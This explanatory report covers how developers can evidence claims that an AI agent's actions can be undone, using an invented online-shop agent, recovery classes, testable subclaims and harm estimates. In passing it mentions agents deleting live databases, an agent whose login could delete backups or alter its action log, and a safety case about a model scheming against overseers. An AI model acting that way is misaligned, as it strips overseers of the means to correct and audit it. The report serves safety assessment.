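# Evidencing reversibility claims in AI safety cases

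## What a reversibility claim says in a safety case

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil have written safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models have recently started to do the same.

Many of those models now work as agents, which means they have tools that let them read and change files, databases and outside services. Their mistakes can therefore leave unwanted changes in those systems. A developer may accept that some mistakes will happen but argue that the deployment is still safe enough because people can fix them afterwards. That argument depends on a reversibility claim, which is the claim that people can undo a deployment, and the changes it made, in time to prevent or limit harm.

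### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, expects a safety case to set out "the trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence" (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot delete customer records". Evidence is a test result, a measurement or some other record that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim; *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge.

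The argument is easy to leave out. A log of successful nightly backups is evidence that copies exist. To conclude that "we can recover the orders", someone has to argue that the copies are complete, that they open, that the agent could not have damaged them, and that staff can load them before customers suffer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found this kind of gap in a published framework for AI and cyberattacks, where no argument connected a claim of "no risk" to the evidence for it.

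*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two components, objectives and scope. Objectives state what counts as safe enough. In the paper's illustration, a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. Scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, and it requires the case to be about outcomes. That last requirement matters a good deal for reversibility, because it calls for a testable outcome such as "after a mass deletion, staff can bring back all but the last day's orders within four hours", rather than a procedure such as "we take a backup every night".

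### How the practice reached AI developers

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Accidents then led to wider use of safety cases. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, lists the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, and notes that these industries already had safety standards, often prescriptive codes. Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988; the operator kept pumping gas after the crew had discovered the fire. After Lord Cullen's report on the disaster, offshore operators had to submit a safety case (NCC Group, 2026). Under a prescriptive code, an operator can install the required equipment and think no further about safety, whereas a safety case requires it to explain why the platform as a whole is safe.

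Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

AI developers became more interested in safety cases in 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) adopted them for models that reach its "critical capability levels", the thresholds at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards. A September update from Google DeepMind (2025) extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Anthropic (2023) first issued its scaling policy in September 2023. The policy later required an "affirmative case" about misalignment risks once a model crossed a certain research threshold, and since February 2026 it has provided for Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models.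 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation will be hard.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but omitted much of the method. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and stays in use until decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release. This criticism applies especially to reversibility claims, because the ability to recover declines over time. For example, a successful recovery test in March is poor evidence that an agent's actions can still be reversed after it gains access to a payment system in June.

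### Where undoing enters the argument

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows where a reversibility claim would fit. Staff first assess what a model could do without safeguards, then add safeguards and assess the residual risk. Deployment goes ahead only once a governance body judges that risk acceptable. The assessment may weigh both the likelihood and the consequences of misuse or misalignment. The framework's examples of safeguards against misalignment are limits on what the model can do, monitoring and escalation, auditing, and alignment training. Recovery isn't among them, but a developer could add it at the same point. It would reduce only the consequences, since the agent would make just as many mistakes but each would supposedly do less harm.

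In an invented example, an online shop has an agent that answers customers. In a typical week the agent takes 10,000 actions: 9,000 reads of orders and product pages, 700 edits to the shop's database, 50 refunds and 250 emails. Tests before launch showed that it sometimes edits the wrong order or refunds the wrong person. In its safety case, the shop accepts these errors and calls the remaining risk tolerable because "we can roll it back".

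In the simplest reversibility argument, the agent's errors would cause harm H in a week and recovery removes a share r of that harm, leaving H × (1 − r). Raising r from 0.70 to 0.97 cuts the remaining harm to a tenth, even if the agent doesn't improve. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on where r comes from, which the phrase "roll it back" doesn't specify.

### Three meanings of "we can roll it back"

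The shop may mean that it can return to an earlier model or configuration. If last Tuesday's update caused the agent to make new errors with refunds, engineers can switch back to Monday's version to stop them, but that doesn't undo what the agent already did. Switching back isn't always possible, either. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so Monday's version may no longer be available. And a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can't recall other people's copies. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

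A shop may instead use "rollback" to mean restoring its data. Staff find the orders that the agent altered and put the old values back, usually from a stored copy. This repairs the records but doesn't change the agent, which will make the same edits again if nobody fixes or stops it. It also doesn't undo anything that happened because of the wrong records before they were corrected.

The most demanding meaning is that the shop can undo effects on other people and systems. The customer has read the email, the bank has moved the money, and the courier has collected a parcel with the wrong address on it. Restoring a copy of the shop's database would not undo any of this. The shop would need the cooperation of people who have no obligation to help.

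Evidence for one of these abilities is not evidence for the others. A test in which staff switched back to Monday's model without error in 40 seconds wouldn't show that they can repair a single order. OpenAI's training guidelines contain the same distinction on a larger scale. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that training pipelines should make it easy to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that staff can remove the influence of its outputs where necessary. Going back to an older model wouldn't remove that influence, since other models may already have learned from those outputs.

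### Restoring, compensating, and effects beyond both

Restoring something means returning it to the exact state it was in before the agent acted. Compensating means taking a further action that offsets an effect without erasing it. For example, if the agent refunds £40 to the wrong customer, the shop can ask for the money back. The customer may refuse, and even if they return the money, the mistake has still caused two transactions and some annoyance. An effect is irreversible if people can neither restore the earlier state nor compensate for the effect. The standard example is disclosing a secret. If the agent emails one customer's medical order to another, the shop can apologise but can't make the recipient forget it.

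| Action | Per week | What staff can do if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 9,000 | Nothing in the database needs undoing |
| Database edit | 700 | Restore the old value, given a good copy |
| Refund | 50 | Compensate, by asking for the money back |
| Email | 250 | Compensate, by sending a correction; irreversible if it disclosed a secret |

The table also shows how a developer could report a true but misleading number. Reads need no undoing and edits can be undone, so the shop can report that 9,700 of 10,000 actions, or 97%, leave nothing it cannot restore. But the concern is the 1,000 actions that change something, and the shop can undo only 700 of those, or 70%. These two percentages, both from the same week, are the values of r in the multiplication above. Neither measures harm, since one email with the customer list attached could do more harm than all 700 edits.

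Timing can move an action from one row to another. A wrong delivery address is restorable until the parcel leaves the warehouse. After that, the shop can only compensate by sending a second parcel. The undo window is the time during which restoring or compensating still works, and a reversibility claim is incomplete unless it states how long that window lasts.

### Backups, snapshots and two recovery targets

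Restoring data usually depends on a backup or a snapshot. A backup is a copy that the organisation keeps apart from the original. A snapshot records a disk or database as it stood at one moment, and often sits on the same storage system as the original. That makes it quick to load, but a fault or command that destroys the storage may destroy the snapshot too. This is a practical concern because AI agents have deleted live databases. Each copy also has a recovery boundary, the set of things it restores. The shop's nightly backup might cover orders but not product photographs or the agent's rules for allowing refunds.

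Organisations commonly set two targets for recovery. The recovery point objective is how much recent data they can accept losing, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long recovery may take. If the shop sets the first at 24 hours and backs up every night, it would at worst lose a full day of work, which is about 100 of the agent's edits plus every order placed since the last backup. If it sets the second at four hours, it accepts being unable to look up orders for up to that long.

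Both targets fit best when people notice the failure at once, as with a dead disk. An agent's bad edit can go unnoticed because it looks like any other edit. If staff take three days to notice a problem, the agent will have made about 300 edits, issued 21 refunds and sent 107 emails, an unknown fraction of them wrong, and the last clean backup will be at least three days old. Restoring that backup would erase three days of genuine orders. Staff could instead pick out the bad edits one at a time, but they would need a trustworthy record of what the agent did. So the shop could meet both targets on paper and still fail to recover from the kind of error an agent is most likely to make.

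The targets are also only intentions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to support its assumptions about performance with experiment or analysis, and "four hours" is such an assumption until somebody has timed a recovery.

### Why the developer's word is weak evidence

A developer benefits when reviewers accept that an agent's errors are easy to reverse, because the agent can then launch sooner, hold more permissions and wait for fewer human approvals. Even honest people who want a system to go live will tend to overestimate how much "we have backups" shows about reversibility.

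The best-known warning is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, describes the aircraft's safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The original manufacturers took four years to write it, did not involve the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and left 40% of the risks not properly dealt with, including the fatal one. He found that military safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted, and that audits tended to examine the process instead of the substance. An auditor who confirms that the shop has a written backup policy would repeat the auditors' mistake.

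Outside review seems to help. Barrett (2026) used a structured method to review a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme against its overseers, and found important concerns. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a different staff member writes a dissent report looking for holes in the safety case, and auditors get enough access to verify it, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hiring auditors does not ensure that they will test recovery rather than just read about it.

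Even a developer with no stake in the answer might not know whether recovery works, because people seldom test it before they need it. The shop's agent reads the database 9,000 times a week, so customers would complain within an hour if that connection broke. But in an ordinary week, nobody restores the database. The backup job could write unreadable files for months, the one engineer who knows the procedure could leave, or the database could grow too large to reload in four hours, and the shop wouldn't find out until it needed the orders back.

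## Dividing the claim into parts that can be tested

The claim "we can roll it back" would be false if the backup were unreadable, if nobody noticed the mistake, or if a refund went to the wrong customer, who kept it. These failures need different tests, so a reviewer has to split the claim up. They first define what recovery would mean for each kind of action, then work through everything else that must go right before staff can carry out the recovery.

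### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how fully someone could recover from them. For each class, it suggests a rule for how freely the agent may act. The shop examples in the table are invented.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | Reading an order |
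| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | Editing a draft product page |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Booking a courier who charges £3 to cancel |
| R3, hard to recover | Human help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Refunding the wrong customer |
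| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act alone | Emailing one customer's order to another |

The refund is in R3 because the shop can't know in advance what recovery will cost or whether the customer will agree to it. Changes to passwords and access rights are also in R3. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an action that nobody has classified counts as R4 until someone shows otherwise.

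The class also depends on who has to recover the change. An edit that a database administrator can reverse in a minute may be hard to recover for a support worker who has to file a request and wait.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the agent acted.
- The responsible party can write that state back without anybody else's help.
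- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the shop's agent changes the delivery address on the wrong order. A log entry with the old address meets only the recording requirement. To restore the address, staff also need permission to edit an order once the warehouse has started packing it. The third requirement fails once the courier has collected the parcel, because an outsider has then acted on the change.

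A developer's label for an action is a judgement and can be wrong. Software can check that the developer has declared a backup and confirmed it before the agent acts, but it can't check that the backup is complete or that no outsider was looking. Sufi agreed with about half of the labels he reviewed in a sample from the paper's registry of tools.

### Counting tools, calls or harm

A developer with a label for every action will be tempted to add the labels up and report a percentage. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, offer a formula for doing so. They use four classes: idempotent, which here means that the action doesn't change the outside world, then reversible, compensable and irreversible. The reversibility ratio of a task T is:

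ρ(T) = (idempotent and reversible tools available for T) ÷ (all tools available for T)

The ratio ρ is meant to predict how easily an agent can adapt when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task, and anyone can calculate it before the agent starts. It is poor evidence of safety. The shop's agent has four tools, for reading, editing, refunding and emailing, and two of them qualify, so ρ is 0.5. If the shop added six more tools for reading, ρ would rise to 0.8, although the agent could do as much damage as before.

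The ratio can also overstate how many actions have an unavoidable cost. Zhai and colleagues state that in a run of n actions, the expected number with an unavoidable cost is at least (1 − ρ) × n. For the shop that would be 5,000 actions a week, but the agent takes only 300, made up of 50 refunds and 250 emails. The bound holds only if the agent uses the tools that carry an unavoidable cost at least as often as their share of all its tools would suggest, and an agent that spends most of its time reading uses them less often than that.

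Such figures are also hard to compare between developers because the published schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message. The shop could reclassify 250 actions a week just by changing which paper it follows.

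The same caution applies to the most reassuring figure from real use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call separately, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits in a row. Even 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 calls, and the percentage doesn't measure how much harm a wrong one would do.

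### Six subclaims

Labels describe what someone could undo after an action, but whether anyone will undo it also depends on other things. The top claim for the shop might be "staff can undo the agent's mistakes in time to limit harm", which requires six subclaims to be true. Each subclaim has at least one defeater, a specific reason it might be false even though the evidence for it is sound.

| Subclaim | Defeater | Observation that would refute it |
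|---|---|---|
| The developer knows all of the agent's effects | An edit sets off another program that nobody listed | A test edit causes an unlisted message to a supplier |
| The agent cannot destroy the means of recovery | The agent's login also has permission to delete backups | A tester with that login deletes a backup |
| The record of the agent's actions is trustworthy | The agent can alter the log or act without leaving an entry | A tester with the agent's login removes an entry and no check detects it |
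| People notice errors within the undo window | A wrong edit looks like any other edit | Staff find a planted wrong address after the parcel has left |
| Recovery works | The backup leaves out a table, or takes too long to load | A timed recovery ends with orders missing, or overruns its target |
| Later legitimate work survives | Loading yesterday's copy erases today's orders | An order placed after the error is gone after recovery |

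The last column matters most to an auditor. If a developer can't name an observation that would refute a subclaim, the subclaim is too vague and needs to be split again. A tester deleting a backup with one of the agent's logins would refute "no login available to the agent can delete a backup", but no result would refute "we take recovery seriously". "Recovery works" can be split into whether the copies open, whether they are complete, and whether the staff on duty can load them within the undo window. Repeated splitting produces a tree with the top claim at the root and individual tests at the leaves.

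Part of the tree follows from Waghmare and Sufi, who write that an undo command alone isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. They think a defensible claim also needs the saved state, the authority to restore it, a verified recovery path, protection for later work, and a boundary that excludes irreversible outside effects. They don't require anyone to notice the error, because their classes concern what is possible once somebody has decided to recover. A safety case has to include noticing, because staff won't use a backup to correct a wrong address they believe is right.

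The subclaims can also conflict. Loading an old copy can satisfy the subclaim about recovery but violate the one about later work, as when Waghmare and Sufi restored files to their original text and deleted a colleague's newer paragraph. Repairing only the incorrect records protects later work but makes recovery depend on the log.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether errors were noticed and corrected in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using Claude to read each run in full and trace where the error began. In 68 runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. New plans typically changed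 the agent's next step but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the problem.

The sample makes recovery look worse than it is, because it contains only failures and so excludes any run in which an agent caught its error and went on to succeed. The 31% is therefore not a detection rate for errors in general, and a sample of failures would almost inevitably contain no complete recoveries. Almost none of the runs touched a shared or outside system, either. The results are more useful for showing why restoring an agent's state falls short. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake again. A developer who counts alerts or restores as recoveries will overstate how many errors staff undo.

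Developers' published material tends to support the subclaim about records much better than the one about recovery. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public documents on agents, mostly research papers. They found a clear account of the agent's tools in 40 and of monitoring or activity traces in 37, but of recovery in only two. Another 38 described recovery partially, for instance with a snapshot that could restore files but not recall a notification. They didn't count a retry as recovery, which seems right, because sending a second email doesn't undo the first. One person did the coding, and a company may well have controls that it doesn't publish, so the count doesn't measure how many agents lack recovery. It does mean that a reviewer who relies on published documents will usually have to ask for more.

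### Estimating the harm that remains

The tree identifies what could fail but treats all failures alike. To compare them, a developer can estimate the expected unrecovered harm, U, over some period such as a week:

U = sum over action types of n × p × h × (1 − q)

Here n is the number of actions of that type, p is the share of them that are wrong, h is the average harm from one error, and q is the chance that someone notices the error in time and undoes it. The following values for the shop are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. The agent gets 1% of each type of action wrong.

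| Action | n | Errors (n × p) | h | Harm with no recovery | q | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database edit | 700 | 7 | 100 | 700 | 0.95 | 35 |
| Refund | 50 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Email | 250 | 2.5 | 50 | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 | | 925 | | 180 |

Recovery cuts the expected harm from 925 to 180, so r, the share of harm that recovery removes, is about 81%. This is a better value than the 97% or 70% the shop could get by counting actions. Emails do the least harm per error, but they account for 125 of the remaining 180 because nobody can unsend them. Spending the budget on perfecting backups would prevent at most 35 of the remaining harm, while halving the number of wrong emails would prevent 62.5.

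An auditor should look hardest at the 0.95 for edits, because the total is most sensitive to it. If the true figure were 0.70, edits would contribute 210 to the total instead of 35, nearly doubling it to 355. The 0.95 is also demanding, because staff can undo a wrong edit only if all six subclaims hold for that edit. If each held 95% of the time, given that the ones before it held, q would be 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. To get 0.95 overall, each would have to hold just over 99% of the time.

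The shop could also get the inputs wrong unintentionally. If it learns of errors only through complaints, it will miss those that no customer noticed, so its p will be too low. Its q will be too high, because the errors it knows about are the ones that somebody caught. The shop could get a fairer estimate by picking a few hundred of the agent's actions at random and checking each by hand.

U is also an average, so it doesn't show how bad the worst week could be. Suppose the shop can undo every wrong edit in 19 weeks out of 20, but in the remaining week the agent deletes the backups. Then q for edits is still 0.95 and the average harm left is still 35. But in the bad week nobody can undo any of the edits, and the shop may also lose its whole order history, which the h of 100 for an ordinary wrong edit doesn't include. A safety case that reports U should also describe the worst plausible week.

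### Whether reversible actions deserve more autonomy

Developers often argue that an agent should need less supervision when people can undo what it does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) also argue that reversibility should be the main basis for deciding how confident an agent must be before it acts, because it determines whether an error can be remedied. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent designed this way. It can isolate a suspicious email or cut off a live session by itself, but it needs human authorisation to wipe data, and it must write a script that reverses each action it proposes.

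People who receive a constant stream of approval requests start clicking "yes" without reading them, so it makes sense to save the requests for actions that are hard to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that approval doesn't make an action any easier to reverse. A wrong email stays sent even if someone approved it, so asking for approval is useful only for catching the mistake beforehand.

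It is less clear how many requests the approach would save. Waghmare and Sufi tested their class-based rules on 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent, most of them in airline, retail and telecom customer service. The rules would have stopped the agent to ask 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a crude rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Letting the agent proceed after saving a copy of a private file removed only one request. Hardly any of the changes that agents made in these settings were restorable in the strict sense, so there were few they could be allowed to make without asking. A coding agent working on private files would probably gain more from the approach. The class-based rules were better at stopping attacks, catching all 29 harmful actions while the crude rule caught 18, but the whole difference came from treating web browsing as a possible leak.

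The main objection is that harm can happen before anyone reverses the action. *SENTINEL-RL* includes a safeguard against quarantining the only working DNS server, which other computers use to look up addresses. One click would end the quarantine, but much of the network would be unusable until then. Waghmare and Sufi accept this point and say that their classes don't replace an assessment of severity. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, likewise suggests human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions" in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which would cover a severe action even if it were easy to undo.

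The formula above ignores this harm because it assumes that a timely undo removes all of h. If a fifth of the harm from a wrong edit occurs before staff restore the old value, the harm left by edits rises from 35 to 168, and the shop's total rises from 180 to 313. Zhai and colleagues' experiments also suggest that undoing an action is not as good as getting it right the first time. In simulated tasks, they gave agents new instructions that contradicted something the agents had already done, and had an AI judge score the outcomes from 1 to 5. Agents that undid everything they could and started again averaged 3.17, compared with 3.79 for agents that had the right instructions from the beginning.

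A subtler objection is that the promise of an undo may make people careless. Bhatia and Neuman call this a moral hazard: if mistakes are easy to reverse, a developer may let the agent guess more often to bother users less, while someone else bears the consequences of the extra mistakes. They compare this to the old argument that drivers with seat belts take more risks, but admit that the effect is disputed for drivers and that nobody has measured it for agents.

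The closest evidence is indirect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants who worked with coding agents checked less when the stakes seemed low, and several checked more carefully after seeing the agent fail. An undo that silently repairs errors could therefore reduce checking both by making the stakes seem lower and by hiding failures that would have made people more careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which even experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. However, Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate of new users, but also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. That looks more like a change in how people supervise than a loss of interest, although neither figure measures how many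 errors they catch.

If the shop's error rate doubled to 2% because staff trusted the undo, the remaining harm would double to 360. That is still far below the 925 with no recovery, and the error rate would have to rise more than fivefold before the shop was worse off than without recovery. Moral hazard is therefore a weak argument against building an undo, but a much stronger one against a safety case that assumes errors will stay at 1% once people have relaxed. An extra wrong edit usually gets fixed, while every extra wrong email adds its full harm, so more freedom for edits seems reasonable in the shop, provided that it doesn't spread to emails.

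Bhatia and Neuman propose keeping a permanent record of every rollback and counting each one against the agent that caused it, much as airlines record near misses. IMDA recommends tracking how often human reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, to check that they are still paying attention. If the shop did both, its managers could see that the agent's error rate had doubled even in a week when staff fixed every wrong edit before a customer noticed.

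## Listing the effects an agent leaves outside the system

Staff can only undo effects they know about, so the first of the six subclaims, that the developer knows all of the agent's effects, needs its own evidence. That evidence usually starts with an inventory of external effects, such as paid refunds and delivered emails, which remain after staff roll back the agent's own state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, observes that these effects often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own what it changed. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

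Before launch, a developer needs an inventory of the kinds of effect the agent could have, so that reviewers can judge the safety case. After launch, the inventory becomes a running list of individual effects, because staff couldn't use the entry "the agent can issue refunds" to identify the 21 customers they need to contact after three days of faulty refunds.

### What each entry contains

The table shows two invented entries for the shop.

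| Field | Refund to the wrong customer | Access key sent to a courier firm |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | £40 moves to a customer's bank account | The courier can look up delivery addresses |
| Who is affected | The customer who got the money, the one still waiting for it, and the shop | Everyone with an order in the system |
| Class | R3, hard to recover | R3, or R4 (irreversible) once the courier has read an address it shouldn't have |
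| Route for undoing it | Ask for the money back | Cancel the key |
| Undo window | No fixed end, but the odds fall once the customer spends the money | Until the courier first uses the key |
| Who must cooperate | The customer | Nobody for the key; the courier for any copies |
| What remains afterwards | Two extra transactions and a late refund | Addresses the courier has already seen |

The people affected may never have dealt with the agent. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete technical record of an action while the person it harmed was never notified of it and has no way to ask for a correction. Of the 63 public documents they reviewed, only one clearly described how someone could challenge what an agent had done.

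An undo route that depends on another party is only as reliable as that party's reasons to help. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that banks can already void fraudulent transactions and social media companies can take down posts. But they expect resistance from businesses that would have to reverse an agent's actions, since an online merchant can't predict demand if orders are often undone. Sometimes the law requires cooperation, as when it lets American consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. An entry should therefore state whether the other party has a legal duty to cooperate, has agreed to by contract, or would be helping the shop voluntarily.

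*Always-On Agents* also recommends linking each effect to the records that led the agent to cause it. If the agent saved a wrong note about the returns policy on Monday and relied on it all week, the links would let staff find the refunds based on that note without checking all 50.

### Compensating steps and what they leave behind

The usual method for undoing a job with several steps comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to stop long jobs from locking data and making everyone else wait. They split a long job into shorter transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and paired each with a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. They called such a job a saga. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

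- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ (the whole job finishes), or
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁ (the job stops after step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order).

Suppose the shop's agent cancels an order by marking it as cancelled, refunding £40 and then emailing the customer. If the bank rejects the refund, the system compensates for the first step by reinstating the order, and the customer never hears about it.

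A compensating step undoes the change a transaction made, rather than restoring the old value. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, a transaction reserves a seat and its compensation subtracts one from the number of reservations. Writing back the number from before the reservation would erase any bookings other customers had made since.

Sagas deal with jobs that stop partway, but an agent's mistakes are often discovered after the job has finished without raising an error. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) also covers that case and sets a strict standard for success. Compensation is "sound" if the database ends up exactly as it would have if the mistaken transaction had never run and the later ones had.

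Their own airline example fails that standard. Customers have reserved 95 of a flight's 100 seats when a mistaken transaction reserves the last five. Another customer asks for three seats, and the system turns them away. The airline then cancels the mistaken booking, which brings the number of reservations back to 95. Without the mistake, that customer would have had three seats, but anyone who checked the recovery by comparing seat counts would conclude that it had worked.

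Compensation is the same as an ordinary undo if nobody read the wrong data before it was corrected. It can also be sound if later transactions only added to or subtracted from the same number, since the order of additions and subtractions doesn't matter. But once a person or program has made a decision based on the wrong value, correcting the value doesn't reverse the decision. Korth and colleagues describe a shop where a sale triggers an order to a supplier and adds the customer to a mailing list. When the customer returns the goods, someone still has to decide whether to cancel the order and whether to keep the customer on the list. The "what remains afterwards" field should record these decisions.

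Some actions can be only partly compensated for, or not at all. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second letter that explains the problem, and telling the bank to stop payment on a mistaken cheque. They concede that it may be impossible to undo a transaction that fires a missile.

The compensating step can also fail. It may contain a bug or need a file that no longer exists, and running it again will probably produce the same error. The system can then neither finish the saga nor back out of it. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose writing a second version of the step that works differently, or having a programmer repair it by hand, which they call practical but "definitely not an elegant solution". They also want the system to store the code for each compensating step before the original step takes effect, since a crash could otherwise destroy the code needed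 for recovery. So for each route in the inventory, an auditor can ask where the shop keeps the compensating procedure and who takes over if it fails.

Several recent systems apply sagas to AI agents, which raises the question of who chooses the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to work out the inputs for the compensating call. A model that refunded the wrong customer could also pick the wrong customer when asking for the money back. Fixed code that reads the customer's number from the original transaction avoids that particular error.

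Another approach is to delay effects that nobody could compensate for. *Janus* (2026) reports that the Atomix system holds irreversible effects until the whole job commits, and that the Cordon system keeps outgoing effects in an outbox until it has validated the complete task. If the shop held every email for ten minutes, staff could delete a wrong one before it left, provided somebody noticed the mistake in time. There is also little evidence that such systems survive crashes. *Janus* reports that Atomix's developers tested stops inside a single process and that Cordon's developers tested a rollback followed by a check that work could resume.

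### Effects that are easy to miss

A developer will probably remember to list refunds and emails, since the agent has a tool for each. Effects that follow from some other action are easier to overlook:

- **Notifications.** Changing an order's status may automatically send the customer a text message. Changing it back may send another, so the repair has an external effect of its own.
- **Triggered automations.** If the agent wrongly lowers a stock count, a separate program may order more from the supplier. The order won't appear among the agent's actions, because the agent didn't place it.
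- **Copied data.** By the time staff correct a wrong address, the courier, the accounting software and a colleague's spreadsheet may all have copies of it.
- **Issued credentials.** A password, access key or sharing link keeps working after staff switch off the agent that created it, and whoever holds it may have used it to create others.
- **Scheduled jobs.** An agent may set up a discount email for next Friday. Nothing has left the shop yet, so a search for outgoing messages finds nothing, but the email will still go out if staff replace only the agent.

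Even a complete list of individual actions can miss the effect of combining them. Tallam (2026) warns in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* about sequences of individually permitted actions that change a business process in a way nobody authorised. For example, the shop might let its agent save customer lists as files and also share files with the courier. Each permission looks harmless alone, but together they allow the agent to disclose the whole customer list.

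### Starting from what the tools declare

The quickest way to begin an inventory is to list what each of the agent's tools can change. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that does this for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. So more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are labelled irreversible. These figures don't show how often agents use each tool.

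The maker of an MCP tool can also attach hints about whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, and whether it deals with the world outside a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi translate these hints into their own classes. They count a read-only tool as having no effect, and any other tool that reaches the outside world as irreversible. Among the remaining tools, they count destructive ones as hard to recover from and the rest as restorable.

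They could make this comparison for 481 tools, and the hints didn't match the registry for 118 of them, or about a quarter. Some mismatches were unavoidable, because the hints can't express compensation, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison counted as mismatches. In 85 of the 118 cases the hint was more cautious than the registry, which would lead the shop to require some unnecessary approvals. The other 33 are more worrying. They include ten tools that are labeled irreversible in the registry but read-only in the hints. A developer who built an inventory by filtering out read-only tools would leave out all ten. The MCP specification warns that users shouldn't trust hints from an untrusted source.

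The registry's labels shouldn't be treated as correct answers, though, because they are drafts written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. He left two more tools unrated for lack of evidence. His review wasn't independent, because he is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. In at least one case, the AI wrongly rated a browser search tool as having no effect, overlooking an option that saves the results to a file.

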